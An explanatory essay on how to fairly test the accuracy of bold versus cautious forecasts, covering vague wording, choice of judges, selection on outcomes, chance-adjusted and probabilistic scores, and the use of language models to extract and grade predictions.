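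The third reading appears in an online discussion, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* The original poster took the remark to mean that deep learning could fully replace radiologists by November 2026, apart from legal requirements for a doctor. A reply points out that radiologists also perform image-guided procedures. According to Mousa, diagnosis takes only about a third of their time.

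On the last reading, the evidence weighs heavily against the remark. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Fortune puts the 2025 figure at $571,000. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) similarly tests the remark by the number of radiologists and marks it as missed.

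Hinton has since described his 2016 prediction as a narrow one. According to AuntMinnie, he told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In an interview transcribed by CEO Interviews, he explained that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. He had also expected that making radiologists more efficient would reduce their number, but it led to more scans.

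This is believable, but few forecasters would ever be wrong if they could choose how to read their predictions after seeing the outcome. The words "do better than radiologists" best support the second reading, and the advice to stop training makes sense only with the fourth. A tester should score these two readings as separate claims, and both fail at five years.

The confidence assigned to a prediction also depends on how much of the quotation the tester uses. "Completely obvious" is at least as strong as "will happen", so 95% is reasonable for Hinton's five-year deadline. But he then said that it might take ten. If "might" means 40%, the median reading in Kucharski's data, the five-year deadline gets the remaining 60%. Because the prediction failed, its squared error is 0.90 at 95% and 0.36 at 60%, so quoting only the first sentence more than doubles the error.

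The forecast's boldness depends on whose opinion we compare it with. Gans recalls that nobody on the stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself, so it was hardly bold compared with opinion in that room. Among radiologists, however, it was highly controversial, according to AuntMinnie.

### What vagueness does to the comparison

After Hinton's talk, Gans and his co-authors discussed his remark in a book about AI. Years later, Gans was relieved to find that they had been more careful than Hinton. They listed five roles that people would keep "at least in the short and medium term", and wrote that radiologists' future depended on whether radiologists were the best people to fill those roles. The first claim could be scored if "medium term" had a date. The second is sensible, but no outcome could contradict it.

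Vagueness helps cautious claims more than bold ones. Suppose changes in a price follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 10%. One forecaster says the price will be "stable" and another says it will "surge". If "stable" means within 5%, the first forecaster has a 38% chance of being right, but if it means within 15%, the chance is 87%. Loosening "surge" from a rise of at least 20% to one of at least 10% raises the second forecaster's chance from 2% to only 16%. Choosing the looser definition afterwards would therefore change about half of the "stable" forecasts from wrong to right, but only about one in seven of the "surge" forecasts. Probability words have the same effect, since "could" leaves far more room for argument than "will".

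Bold forecasters can be vague too. Luu found the futurist John Naisbitt's predictions, and most of Alvin Toffler's, too vague to score. Caution doesn't require vagueness, since the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's grading, mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of other people's bad bets.

A tester can't assume that cautious and bold predictions include equal shares of unscorable claims, and has to report the share for each group. Suppose that of 100 cautious claims, 40 are too vague to score and 54 of the other 60 come true. Of 100 bold claims, 10 are too vague and 27 of the other 90 come true. If the tester drops the vague claims, the cautious group is 90% accurate and the bold group 30%. If the tester keeps them, accuracy ranges from 54% (all vague claims false) to 94% (all true) for the cautious group, and from 27% to 37% for the bold one.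 The true gap could be from 17 to 67 points.

### The choice of judge

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made many predictions for 2009, and several people have graded these or other predictions of his.

| Judge | Predictions graded | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, one count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, another count | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers recruited by Armstrong | 172 from the 1999 book | 42% |
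| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | Same book | 30% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

Kurzweil defended his record at length in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). The 86% includes 12 predictions that were off by a year or two. Luu's 7% is for a list that a supporter of Kurzweil had cited as evidence for the 86%. The volunteers' results are from *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). Armstrong asked them to rate predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, and the percentages combine "true" with "weakly true". Slightly more than 10% of the predictions were impossible to decide.

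The lists differ, so the table overstates how much the judge alone matters. But the two groups of volunteers used the same book and scale, and their scores for Kurzweil still differed by 12 points. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested several reasons for the wider gap between Kurzweil and everyone else. Vague predictions score higher when read charitably, and Kurzweil reads his own more charitably than anyone else does. He and his judges may also disagree about how widespread a technology is, or about what "typical" means. The score also depends on how the judge divides the text. The prediction about roads scores one out of two if the halves count separately, and zero out of one if both have to be right.

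These percentages don't show whether Kurzweil forecasts well, because there is no reference forecast to compare them with. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, since the predictions were so specific, but when a reader asked what the chance rate was, nobody had calculated it.

People should never judge their own predictions. At least two outsiders should judge each claim using a written test, with "cannot decide" as an option, and the tester should publish how often they disagreed.

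### Letting language models write and settle the claims

Grading by hand is slow. Even with AI assistance, Bosse and colleagues' expert averaged 13 minutes per question, which would be about 325 hours for all 1,499. Their system drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other AI agents then rejected any that were ambiguous, trivial or hard to settle. From the hundred questions checked by hand, they estimate that about 4% of the final questions were impossible to settle, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

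Months later, three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth, using a different model, was consulted when they disagreed. The estimated error rate was 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. The agents had trouble using databases that require filling in a form. They also had trouble confirming that obscure events had not happened, because newspapers don't report, for example, that an agency has not published a tender.

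*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested smaller models on 1,189 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi, giving them search results. A vote among three models, weighted by their confidence, was right 83% of the time. When all three agreed with high confidence, as they did on 47% of the questions, they were right 98% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to 76%, partly because some models abandoned correct answers when others confidently disagreed. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but sending split votes to a person is still an easy safeguard.

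Wen and colleagues tested models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the models matched the final ruling in 71% to 90% of cases. These figures measure agreement with the voters, who may have been wrong about the suit.

Grading errors can bias a comparison of cautious and bold forecasts if they mostly go in one direction. In one of Kota's examples, the question was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass a certain level. It did, but the search results contained only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no". His other examples of missing or misread evidence also ended in a wrong "no". If that pattern is general, automated grading favours people who predicted that nothing would happen. The sample that Bosse and colleagues checked had one wrong "yes" and one wrong "no", too few errors to show whether the pattern is general.

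Even random grading errors distort the comparison. If a grader gets 5% of outcomes wrong at random, a group of claims that come true 90% of the time appears to come true 86% of the time, and a group that comes true 10% of the time appears to do so 14% of the time. Claims that come true 1% of the time appear to come true nearly 6% of the time, which makes the boldest forecasters look about six times as successful as they are. A tester who uses automated grading should therefore check a sample from each group by hand, and check more of the bold claims that the models marked as true.

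## Collecting predictions without choosing them by outcome

People often remember a prediction because of how it turned out, so careful wording and honest grading don't help a tester who starts from remembered predictions. Choosing which predictions to judge after seeing what happened is called *selection on outcomes*, and it can make bold forecasters look much worse or much better than they are.

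### What memory does to hit rates

Suppose forecasters have made 1,000 dramatic claims, of which 10% came true, and 1,000 modest claims, of which 80% came true. Years later, people recall 50% of the dramatic claims that came true, because correctly predicting a crash makes someone famous. They also recall 20% of the dramatic claims that didn't, because people joke about them. Modest claims are dull, so people recall only 1% of those that came true and 2% of those that didn't.

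| | True claims recalled | False claims recalled | Remembered hit rate | Real hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest claims | 8 of 800 | 4 of 200 | 67% | 80% |
| Dramatic claims | 50 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 22% | 10% |
| Dramatic claims, if people recall only 2% of the misses | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 74% | 10% |

In the first two rows, the groups are still in the right order when people judge from memory, but the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 45. In the last row, people have forgotten most of the dramatic misses, so the dramatic claims look more reliable than the modest ones, even though the forecasters' accuracy hasn't changed.

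The general rule is

remembered odds = real odds × (share of hits recalled / share of misses recalled).

In this example, the real odds of a dramatic claim coming true are 1 to 9, a hit rate of 10%. If people recall hits 2.5 times as readily as misses, the remembered odds are 2.5 to 9, or 22%. If they recall misses twice as readily as hits, the remembered hit rate is about 5%. Dramatic claims have a higher remembered hit rate than modest ones once people are more than 18 times as likely to recall a dramatic hit as a dramatic miss. Nobody knows this ratio for real predictions, so the bias can't be corrected.

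People selectively remember both failed and successful predictions. Lists of the worst technology predictions collect only failures. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers looked for predictions that had come true, and the Guardian ran the headline "He told us so" in 2009. Luu accuses most of the futurists he graded of making many predictions and counting only the ones that came true.

Choosing predictions by outcome can also make cautious forecasters look worse than they were. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with Harvard Business Review, Denrell (2013) discusses the people who thought Elvis or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. They were probably being sensible, given the evidence they had. We know what they said only because the Beatles succeeded and someone looked for it, and nobody looks for correct dismissals of forgotten bands.

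### Judging forecasters by the big events

Listing the major surprises of the past twenty years and checking who foresaw them is a flawed test, even when the tester has every forecast on file. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a part that was pure luck. The knowable part accounted for a third of the variance, which is equivalent to a signal with a reliability of one third.

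One study compared three forecasters. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known about each outcome in advance and reported it. Another had no information about individual cases and always predicted the average. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but always added 2.5 standard deviations to the prediction, which is far too much.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
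|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's error is about four times the perfect forecaster's across all outcomes, but it is the smallest of the three when only the largest 5% of outcomes are counted.

An outcome in the top 5% usually combines a high knowable part with good luck. These outcomes average about 2.06. The perfect forecaster can't foresee the luck, so it predicts about a third of that, or 0.69, and falls short by about 1.4 on average. The extremist predicts about 3.19 and overshoots by only about 1.1. By keeping only the highest outcomes, the tester has selected the cases where a forecast that is far too high has the smallest error.

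Selecting predictions by what they forecast doesn't bias the test. When the perfect forecaster predicts 1, the outcomes average 1, and average outcomes match average forecasts in any group of cases the tester picks by looking at the forecasts. When the extremist predicts 3, the outcomes average 0.5, which exposes the bias. A tester can therefore collect every forecast of a recession and count how many recessions followed, but starting with the recessions and counting who forecast them would select by outcome. Comparing bold claims with cautious ones is also legitimate, because boldness depends only on the claim and the reference forecast, which both exist before the outcome.

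The problem shrinks as events become more predictable. Lerch and colleagues' formulas imply that the extremist beats the perfect forecaster on squared error in the top 5% of outcomes only if luck accounts for more than about 61% of the variance. Judging astronomers only by eclipses would do no harm because eclipses are so predictable, but economists and seismologists work with much weaker signals.

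In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. A seismologist who expects scrutiny only after an earthquake has a strong incentive to predict earthquakes constantly.

Someone who cares mostly about disasters can still keep all the cases and score each forecaster on the probability they gave to a disaster in each one, whether or not it happened. When Lerch and colleagues scored the upper range of outcomes this way, the perfect forecaster's error was 0.018 and the extremist's was 0.575. Focusing the score on disasters may even be unnecessary, because in several of their simulations an ordinary score over all cases distinguished between forecasters at least as well.

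### The people who called it

In 2010 Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction of an extreme event may be evidence of poor judgment. In their model, as summarised in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare. Forecasters who overreact to signals predict them often, and so make most of the correct predictions of extreme outcomes.

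We can quantify this using the forecasters from the earlier comparison, who all see the same signal with a reliability of one third. One weights the signal by its reliability, and another takes it at face value. A boom is an outcome in the top 5%, and a boom call is a forecast that reaches that level. About 50 of every 1,000 outcomes are booms. Over 1,000 forecasts, the face-value forecaster makes about 171 boom calls, of which about 30 are right, while the careful one makes about two, of which one is right. If the two types are equally common, someone who has called a boom correctly has roughly a 96% chance of being the face-value type, whose average squared error is three times that of the careful type.

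Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. The analyst who correctly predicted six extreme events, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. According to Denrell, that analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The most accurate forecasters overall stayed close to conventional wisdom.

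Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few forecasters to predict high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He attributed his prediction to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

The field evidence is thin. A post on the markets blog Daily Speculations questions why the study used data only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. It also objects to the measure, which counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. The share of extreme outcomes that a forecaster predicted had a correlation of 0.53 with that forecaster's average error. The post argues that this would happen by chance, because people who often stray from the average will usually have large errors.

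That last objection mostly restates Denrell and Fang's own explanation. They claim that the hits and the errors both come from often straying from the consensus, which is a good reason not to be impressed by the hits. The 20% cutoff is a bigger worry because short-term American interest rates were around 1% for part of those years, so a forecast could count as extreme for being 0.2 points from the consensus. Three years of forecasts from one survey were also exposed to the same few surprises, so the 55 forecasters aren't 55 independent tests.

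The result fits the longer record of growth forecasts that Laster and colleagues studied, in which independent consultants' forecasts were furthest from the consensus and had the largest errors. But Denrell goes too far in saying that successful bold predictions reveal nothing about competence, because a face-value forecaster's predictions are informative once someone corrects them.

### Choosing the source before looking

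Before checking any outcomes, the tester chooses a complete source, such as one book, one wave of a survey, all the questions in a forecasting tournament like Tetlock's, or every front page of a website for a month. The tester writes down a rule for what counts as a prediction and keeps everything that fits it. The tester also logs each dropped claim with a reason, such as "no deadline" or "duplicate of claim 14", so that readers can check whether the cautious or the bold group lost more claims.

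A study also needs a rule for choosing forecasters. When an organisation asked the public *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, one commenter admitted they were tempted to name a well-known sceptic of AI progress, only because they disagreed with him and expected him to look bad.

Some filtering is harmless because it happens before anyone knows the outcome. If a newspaper prints dramatic forecasts and ignores dull ones, a sample of everything it printed will contain too many dramatic claims, but the hit rate among them will be about right for dramatic claims that reach print. Medical journals have a worse problem because they choose after the result is in. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, explains that studies with statistically significant results are more likely to be published, and that negative results may appear later than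 positive ones. A tester who collected every published trial of a drug would still have a sample selected by outcome.

A tester can unintentionally select predictions by outcome by counting them before their deadlines. Suppose that in 2021 people made 100 predictions that some change would happen by the end of 2030, and that 30 of them will come true, spread evenly over the ten years. At the end of 2025, 15 have come true and none has missed its deadline. If the tester counts only settled predictions, everyone who predicted a change will appear to have been right, and everyone who predicted that the same change would not happen will appear to have been wrong. The tester should include only predictions whose deadline has passed, whether or not events settled them early.

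### What the futurist samples found

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines how well thoughtful people had predicted technology decades ahead. To avoid choosing people who were famous for being right, Karnofsky picked the "Big Three" of science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and used only their non-fiction. The research firm Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of it, pulled out every prediction about technology it could find, and hired people to score them. Arb also offered readers $5 for each error they found.

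| Writer | Right, among predictions scored right or wrong | Right, among the difficult ones | Range if ambiguous claims and near misses were all wrong or all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 35–56% |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 40–54% |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 28–39% |

The scorers rated difficulty from 1 ("already generally known") to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"), which is close to a rating of boldness. In the table, 4 and 5 count as difficult. Across the three writers, 40% of the difficult predictions came true, compared with 45% of the others. Bold predictions therefore seem to have done almost as well as the rest, and for Asimov and Clarke the difficult ones came true more often.

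Hindsight could easily have produced this, because the scorers could see which predictions had come true when they rated difficulty, and they may have rated those as harder. Hindsight can also lower a rating, since a correct prediction may seem obvious once the result is familiar. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact each other anywhere on Earth. Arb later lowered the prediction's difficulty rating to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed.

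Most of the predictions in Arb's sample had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky chose not to have Arb record how confident the writers sounded, so the data can't show whether they were overconfident. Narrow categories also contain few predictions that can be scored. Asimov's rate rises to 83% for difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, but only six of those have a clear verdict. A tester should choose the main category in advance, because with this many, one will nearly always look impressive.

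Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which is also a way to choose people without regard to outcomes. Among those whose predictions were clear enough to score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% right. Luu wanted to know what good predictors did differently, so he added some people he remembered as having been right, including the programmer Steve Yegge (50%) and the early leaders of Microsoft. He acknowledges that this could introduce bias. His conclusion that deep knowledge of a subject separates the two groups may be correct, but he chose one group from a list and the other for its success. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) discusses this kind of mistake. Looking only at successful people can't show how many unsuccessful people had the same qualities.

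Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about how to read the scores. Karnofsky thinks Asimov did impressively for a casual effort by getting about half of his non-obvious predictions right. Luu replies that a near miss is a miss, and that Arb marked as right some statements that predicted nothing. One said that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, and another was a series of questions about computers in sport. Luu is right that hit rates for such loosely worded claims can't be compared with hit rates for dated claims.

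Their disagreement over Kurzweil is partly about how to combine ratings. Volunteers rated his predictions for 2019 on the same five-point scale that Armstrong had used for 2009. Of all their ratings, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu points out that volunteers skipped predictions as they pleased, so these totals depend on which ones they chose to rate. He instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of 105 were closest to "true". But only 32 of the 105, or 30%, were closest to "false". Averaging moves results toward the middle of the scale, because a prediction's average can be closest to "true" only if nearly all its raters agree. So 3% is too harsh, and it would be fairer to report how many predictions most raters put on the true side.

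A single book makes a cleaner sample. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) looked at a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. According to Karnofsky, a 2002 study judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90–95% sure of their forecasts, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks 45% is a respectable rate for interesting claims about a time 33 years away.

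### Following medical promises for twenty years

The best-designed of these samples comes from medicine. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and two colleagues collected 101 articles that six leading basic science journals had published between 1979 and 1983. Each article clearly stated that its findings promised a new treatment or a new way to prevent disease. They then looked up what had come of each promise by October 2002.

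| Stage reached by October 2002 | Promising findings, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one positive randomised trial | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

The researchers fixed the period and the journals, so the failures stayed in the sample. If they had started with the five licensed treatments and looked back, they would have found a hopeful article behind each one and might have concluded that such promises are reliable.

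This does not prove the scientists were overconfident. Saying that a finding holds promise is closer to "could" than to "will", and the articles gave no probabilities or deadlines to score. There was also no comparison group of articles from the same journals that made no such promises. If only one in a thousand of those had led to a licensed treatment, five in 101 would be strong evidence that the promises were informative. Some findings may also have needed more time to lead to a treatment, though those without a published human study after 10 to 12 years rarely got one later.

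The cohort shows that a base rate can depend heavily on details a reader might overlook. Findings with an industry author reached clinical testing about eight times as fast as those without one, with a plausible range of three to nineteen. Using a single base rate for all medical promises would therefore make the industry ones look bolder than they were.

### Letting language models find the predictions

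Reading everything takes a long time, and Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether language models could do part of the work on one newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. OpenAI's o1 model found 15, of which 10 matched Arb's, and it gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had. The number of predictions found varied between runs, from 12 to 17 for o1 and from 6 to 17 for GPT-4o, an older model.

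Spicer had first tried a New York Times article, but OpenAI's content filter kept blocking it, even after he deleted the mentions of thermonuclear war. He came to suspect that the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI was the reason. A tester should log any blocked text as an exclusion, because a filter that did block writing about war would remove dramatic predictions in particular.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) describes a similar test on a long scenario that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. A person found 33 predictions. The model o3-mini listed 29, of which the person judged 23 valid. The model merged separate claims into one, gave a prediction from the 2024 section a deadline of 2030, and later graded a prediction for 2030 as if that year had already passed. The person missed two predictions that the model found, including one that contained the word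 "predict".

The article gives three examples of passages that the model missed entirely. They were predictions that a certain technique wouldn't work nearly as well as people had hoped, that AI systems would not yet be reliable at most tasks, and that AIs would not cleverly deceive people. All three are about limits, or about something not happening. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern, but if a model tended to miss such predictions, the tester would collect too few cautious claims and have no sign that any were missing.

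Even with newer models, the tester should run the extraction several times and combine the lists, require an exact quotation for every claim, and have a person read a random sample of the pages in full and list the claims. The tester should then compare that person's list with the model's to find the share of claims the model missed, separately for bold and cautious claims.

### Models that already know what happened

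In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a language model grade ten-year-old discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers (Karpathy, 2025, *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*). He used every front page from December 2015, with 30 articles a day for 31 days, so the source was complete and had a clear boundary. The 930 queries cost about $58 and took about an hour.

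The next step would be a problem in a serious test. Karpathy's prompt told the model to use "our benefit of hindsight", find out what had happened, and give awards for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments. It then asked for grades for specific people, so the model already knew the outcomes when it chose whom to grade. Someone who had correctly written that a new product would change very little might not get a grade. Karpathy wanted interesting reading and got it, but the average grades in his hall of fame can't show whether bold commenters predicted better than cautious ones. To test that, the tester would have the model list every prediction and freeze the list before looking up the outcomes.

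Separating the steps doesn't remove what a model learned in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a government loan to Kodak in July 2020, after which the company's shares soared. A model's training data probably includes both the announcement and the next day's news about the share price, so its prediction of the loan's effect may just be recall.

One solution is to use a model that was not trained on later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before a given date. The model with a 2020 cutoff gets worse and worse at predicting text from later years, which suggests that its training data included nothing from those years. *DatedGPT* also measures the benefit of hindsight. Trading signals from a version trained on later text earned 33.0 basis points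 (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with 28.3 for the version without it. Two other models from an earlier project also benefited, but the ChronoGPT models didn't, perhaps because their forecasts were weak to begin with.

Models like these would be good for rating boldness blind, because their training data can't include how predictions from their cutoff year turned out. But 100 billion tokens is far less training data than leading models use, so their estimates of what seemed likely in 2020 may be poor. A tester could check those estimates against surveys from the time.

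Search tools can reveal outcomes to a model even when its training data doesn't contain them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a test in which a model answered 177 old Metaculus questions and, after a statistical adjustment, had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Critics suspect that some articles the model retrieved carried the wrong date, or that the researchers misjudged when its training data ended. The model's lead adds up to about 0.32 points of squared error over all 177 questions, and a 50% forecast adds 0.25 points whatever the outcome. Finding the answers to just two questions it would otherwise have put at 50% would account for the whole lead.

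## Scoring predictions against what was already likely

Scoring predictions by the share that came true favours anyone who makes easy claims, as critics of one weather forecaster noticed in 1884.

### Finley's tornadoes

From March to May of that year, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, stated twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 American districts were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996) pools the results in *The Finley Affair* and, like Finley, counts each "favourable" as a tornado forecast.

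| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

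Finley's tornado forecasts were still much better than chance. Tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of cases, so forecasting one was a bold claim, and 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts came true. If he had made those 100 forecasts at random, he could have expected about 1.8 of them to be right (100 × 51 / 2,803), so about 26 of his 28 hits were beyond chance. The same calculation for "no tornado" shows that chance would account for about 2,654 of his 2,680 correct forecasts, which again leaves 26. His cautious forecasts were right 99% of the time and his bold ones only 28%, but chance accounts for nearly all of the cautious successes and hardly any of the bold ones.

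Two scores that allow for chance date from this dispute. The Heidke score is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the forecaster achieved. Chance would have given Finley about 2,655.6 correct forecasts of both kinds, so his score is

(2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 0.36.

The Peirce score, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce published in November 1884, is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted, minus the share of quiet cases in which the forecaster raised a false alarm:

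28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52.

Someone who always says "no tornado" gets zero on both.

The two scores weigh mistakes differently. With these totals, a missed tornado lowers the Peirce score by 1/51 and a false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so a miss lowers it 54 times as much. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, think this weighting is right for rare disasters, where a missed warning is usually worse than a false alarm. They compare two forecasters who each make six mistakes in 511 forecasts. One raises five false alarms and misses one event, while the other raises one false alarm and misses five. The Heidke score is 0.62 for both, but the Peirce score is 0.82 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

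The Peirce score is less suitable for judging commentators. Suppose Finley had issued 1,000 tornado forecasts and predicted 50 of the 51 tornadoes. His Peirce score would have risen to 0.64, even though 95% of his warnings were false, while his Heidke score would have fallen to 0.06. The Peirce score would similarly benefit a pundit who predicts a crash every year. Testers should decide which mistakes matter more and choose the score accordingly before they start counting.

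These scores are also easy to misread. Finley's tornado forecasts have an odds ratio of about 45, which means that the odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher after he forecast one than after he forecast none. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives this ratio and interprets it as 45-to-1 odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm, but 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

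### Scores for probabilities

Finley's wording was weaker than the table suggests, since favourable conditions often produce nothing. A forecaster who gives probabilities needs a score that uses them. If p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 if the claim came true, 0 if it didn't), the two standard scores for a claim are

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the claim came true, and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't.

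The tester averages either score over all the claims, and a lower average is better. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If a claim's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second part, and the first part is smallest when p equals q. A simpler score, such as the plain gap between p and o, would encourage overconfident predictions. A forecaster facing a 70% chance would expect a gap of 0.42 after honestly saying 70%, but only 0.30 after claiming 100%.

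The two standard scores, Brier and logarithmic, differ most when a forecaster is sure and wrong. Raising the stated probability of a false claim from 90% to 99.9% raises its Brier score from 0.81 to just under 1. The same change triples its logarithmic score, from 2.3 to 6.9, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite score. The logarithmic score is therefore better at exposing extreme overconfidence, but one mistake can ruin a long record. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses the Brier score partly because its forecasters often said 0% or 100%. Logarithmic scoring would require adjusting those answers to avoid infinite scores, and there is little reason to prefer one of the many possible adjustments.

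*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrongly recorded outcomes can reward forecasters for stating less confidence than they have. Suppose a forecaster is rightly 99.9% sure of many claims, but the grader records 2% of outcomes wrongly. Saying 99.9% gives an average logarithmic score of 0.146 (lower is better), and saying 98% gives 0.102.

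Neither score takes account of how easy the claims were. The skill score does, by comparing the forecaster with the reference forecast on the same claims:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average score / reference's average score).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who only matches the reference scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score.

### Two groups of a hundred claims

Suppose a cautious group makes 100 claims, such as "the government will survive the year", and gives each a 90% chance. The reference forecast also gives each of them 90%, and 88 come true. The group's Brier score is

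0.88 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.12 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.106.

The reference has the same score, because it gave the same probabilities, so the group's skill is zero.

A dramatic group also makes 100 claims and gives each a 90% chance. The reference probability for each is only 10%, and 30 come true. The group's Brier score is 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.81 = 0.570, and the reference's is 0.30 × 0.81 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.250, so the group's skill is 1 − 0.570/0.250 = −1.28.

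The tester recalibrates the dramatic group by replacing its 90% with 30%, the rate at which its claims came true. The group's Brier score becomes 0.30 × 0.49 + 0.70 × 0.09 = 0.210, which is better than the reference score.

| | Brier score | Reference's Brier score | Skill (Brier) | Skill (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group, as stated (90%) | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious group, recalibrated (88%) | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
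| Dramatic group, as stated (90%) | 0.570 | 0.250 | −1.28 | −1.15 |
| Dramatic group, recalibrated (30%) | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Anyone who took the dramatic group's predictions literally would have done far worse than by using the reference. But someone who knew the group's track record would have learned from those predictions which unlikely events were three times as likely as the reference implied. The cautious group's predictions added no information to the reference.

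The 0.16 figure depends on a 30% rate that the tester took from the same claims it then scored. That gives almost no unfair advantage when one rate covers a hundred claims, but if the tester recalibrated each claim separately, every forecaster would look perfect. It is safer to learn the rate from earlier claims and apply it to later ones.

The claims also have to be reasonably independent. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who faces many questions about American politics in 2025. The answers depend on the 2024 presidential election, which looks like a coin toss. An honest forecaster averages over both results, while a gambler picks a winner, answers every question as if that candidate had won, and gets an excellent score half the time. If the dramatic group's 30 successes all followed from one election, they would amount to one lucky guess. The tester should therefore count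 the separate events behind the successes and, if possible, score predictions from several periods.

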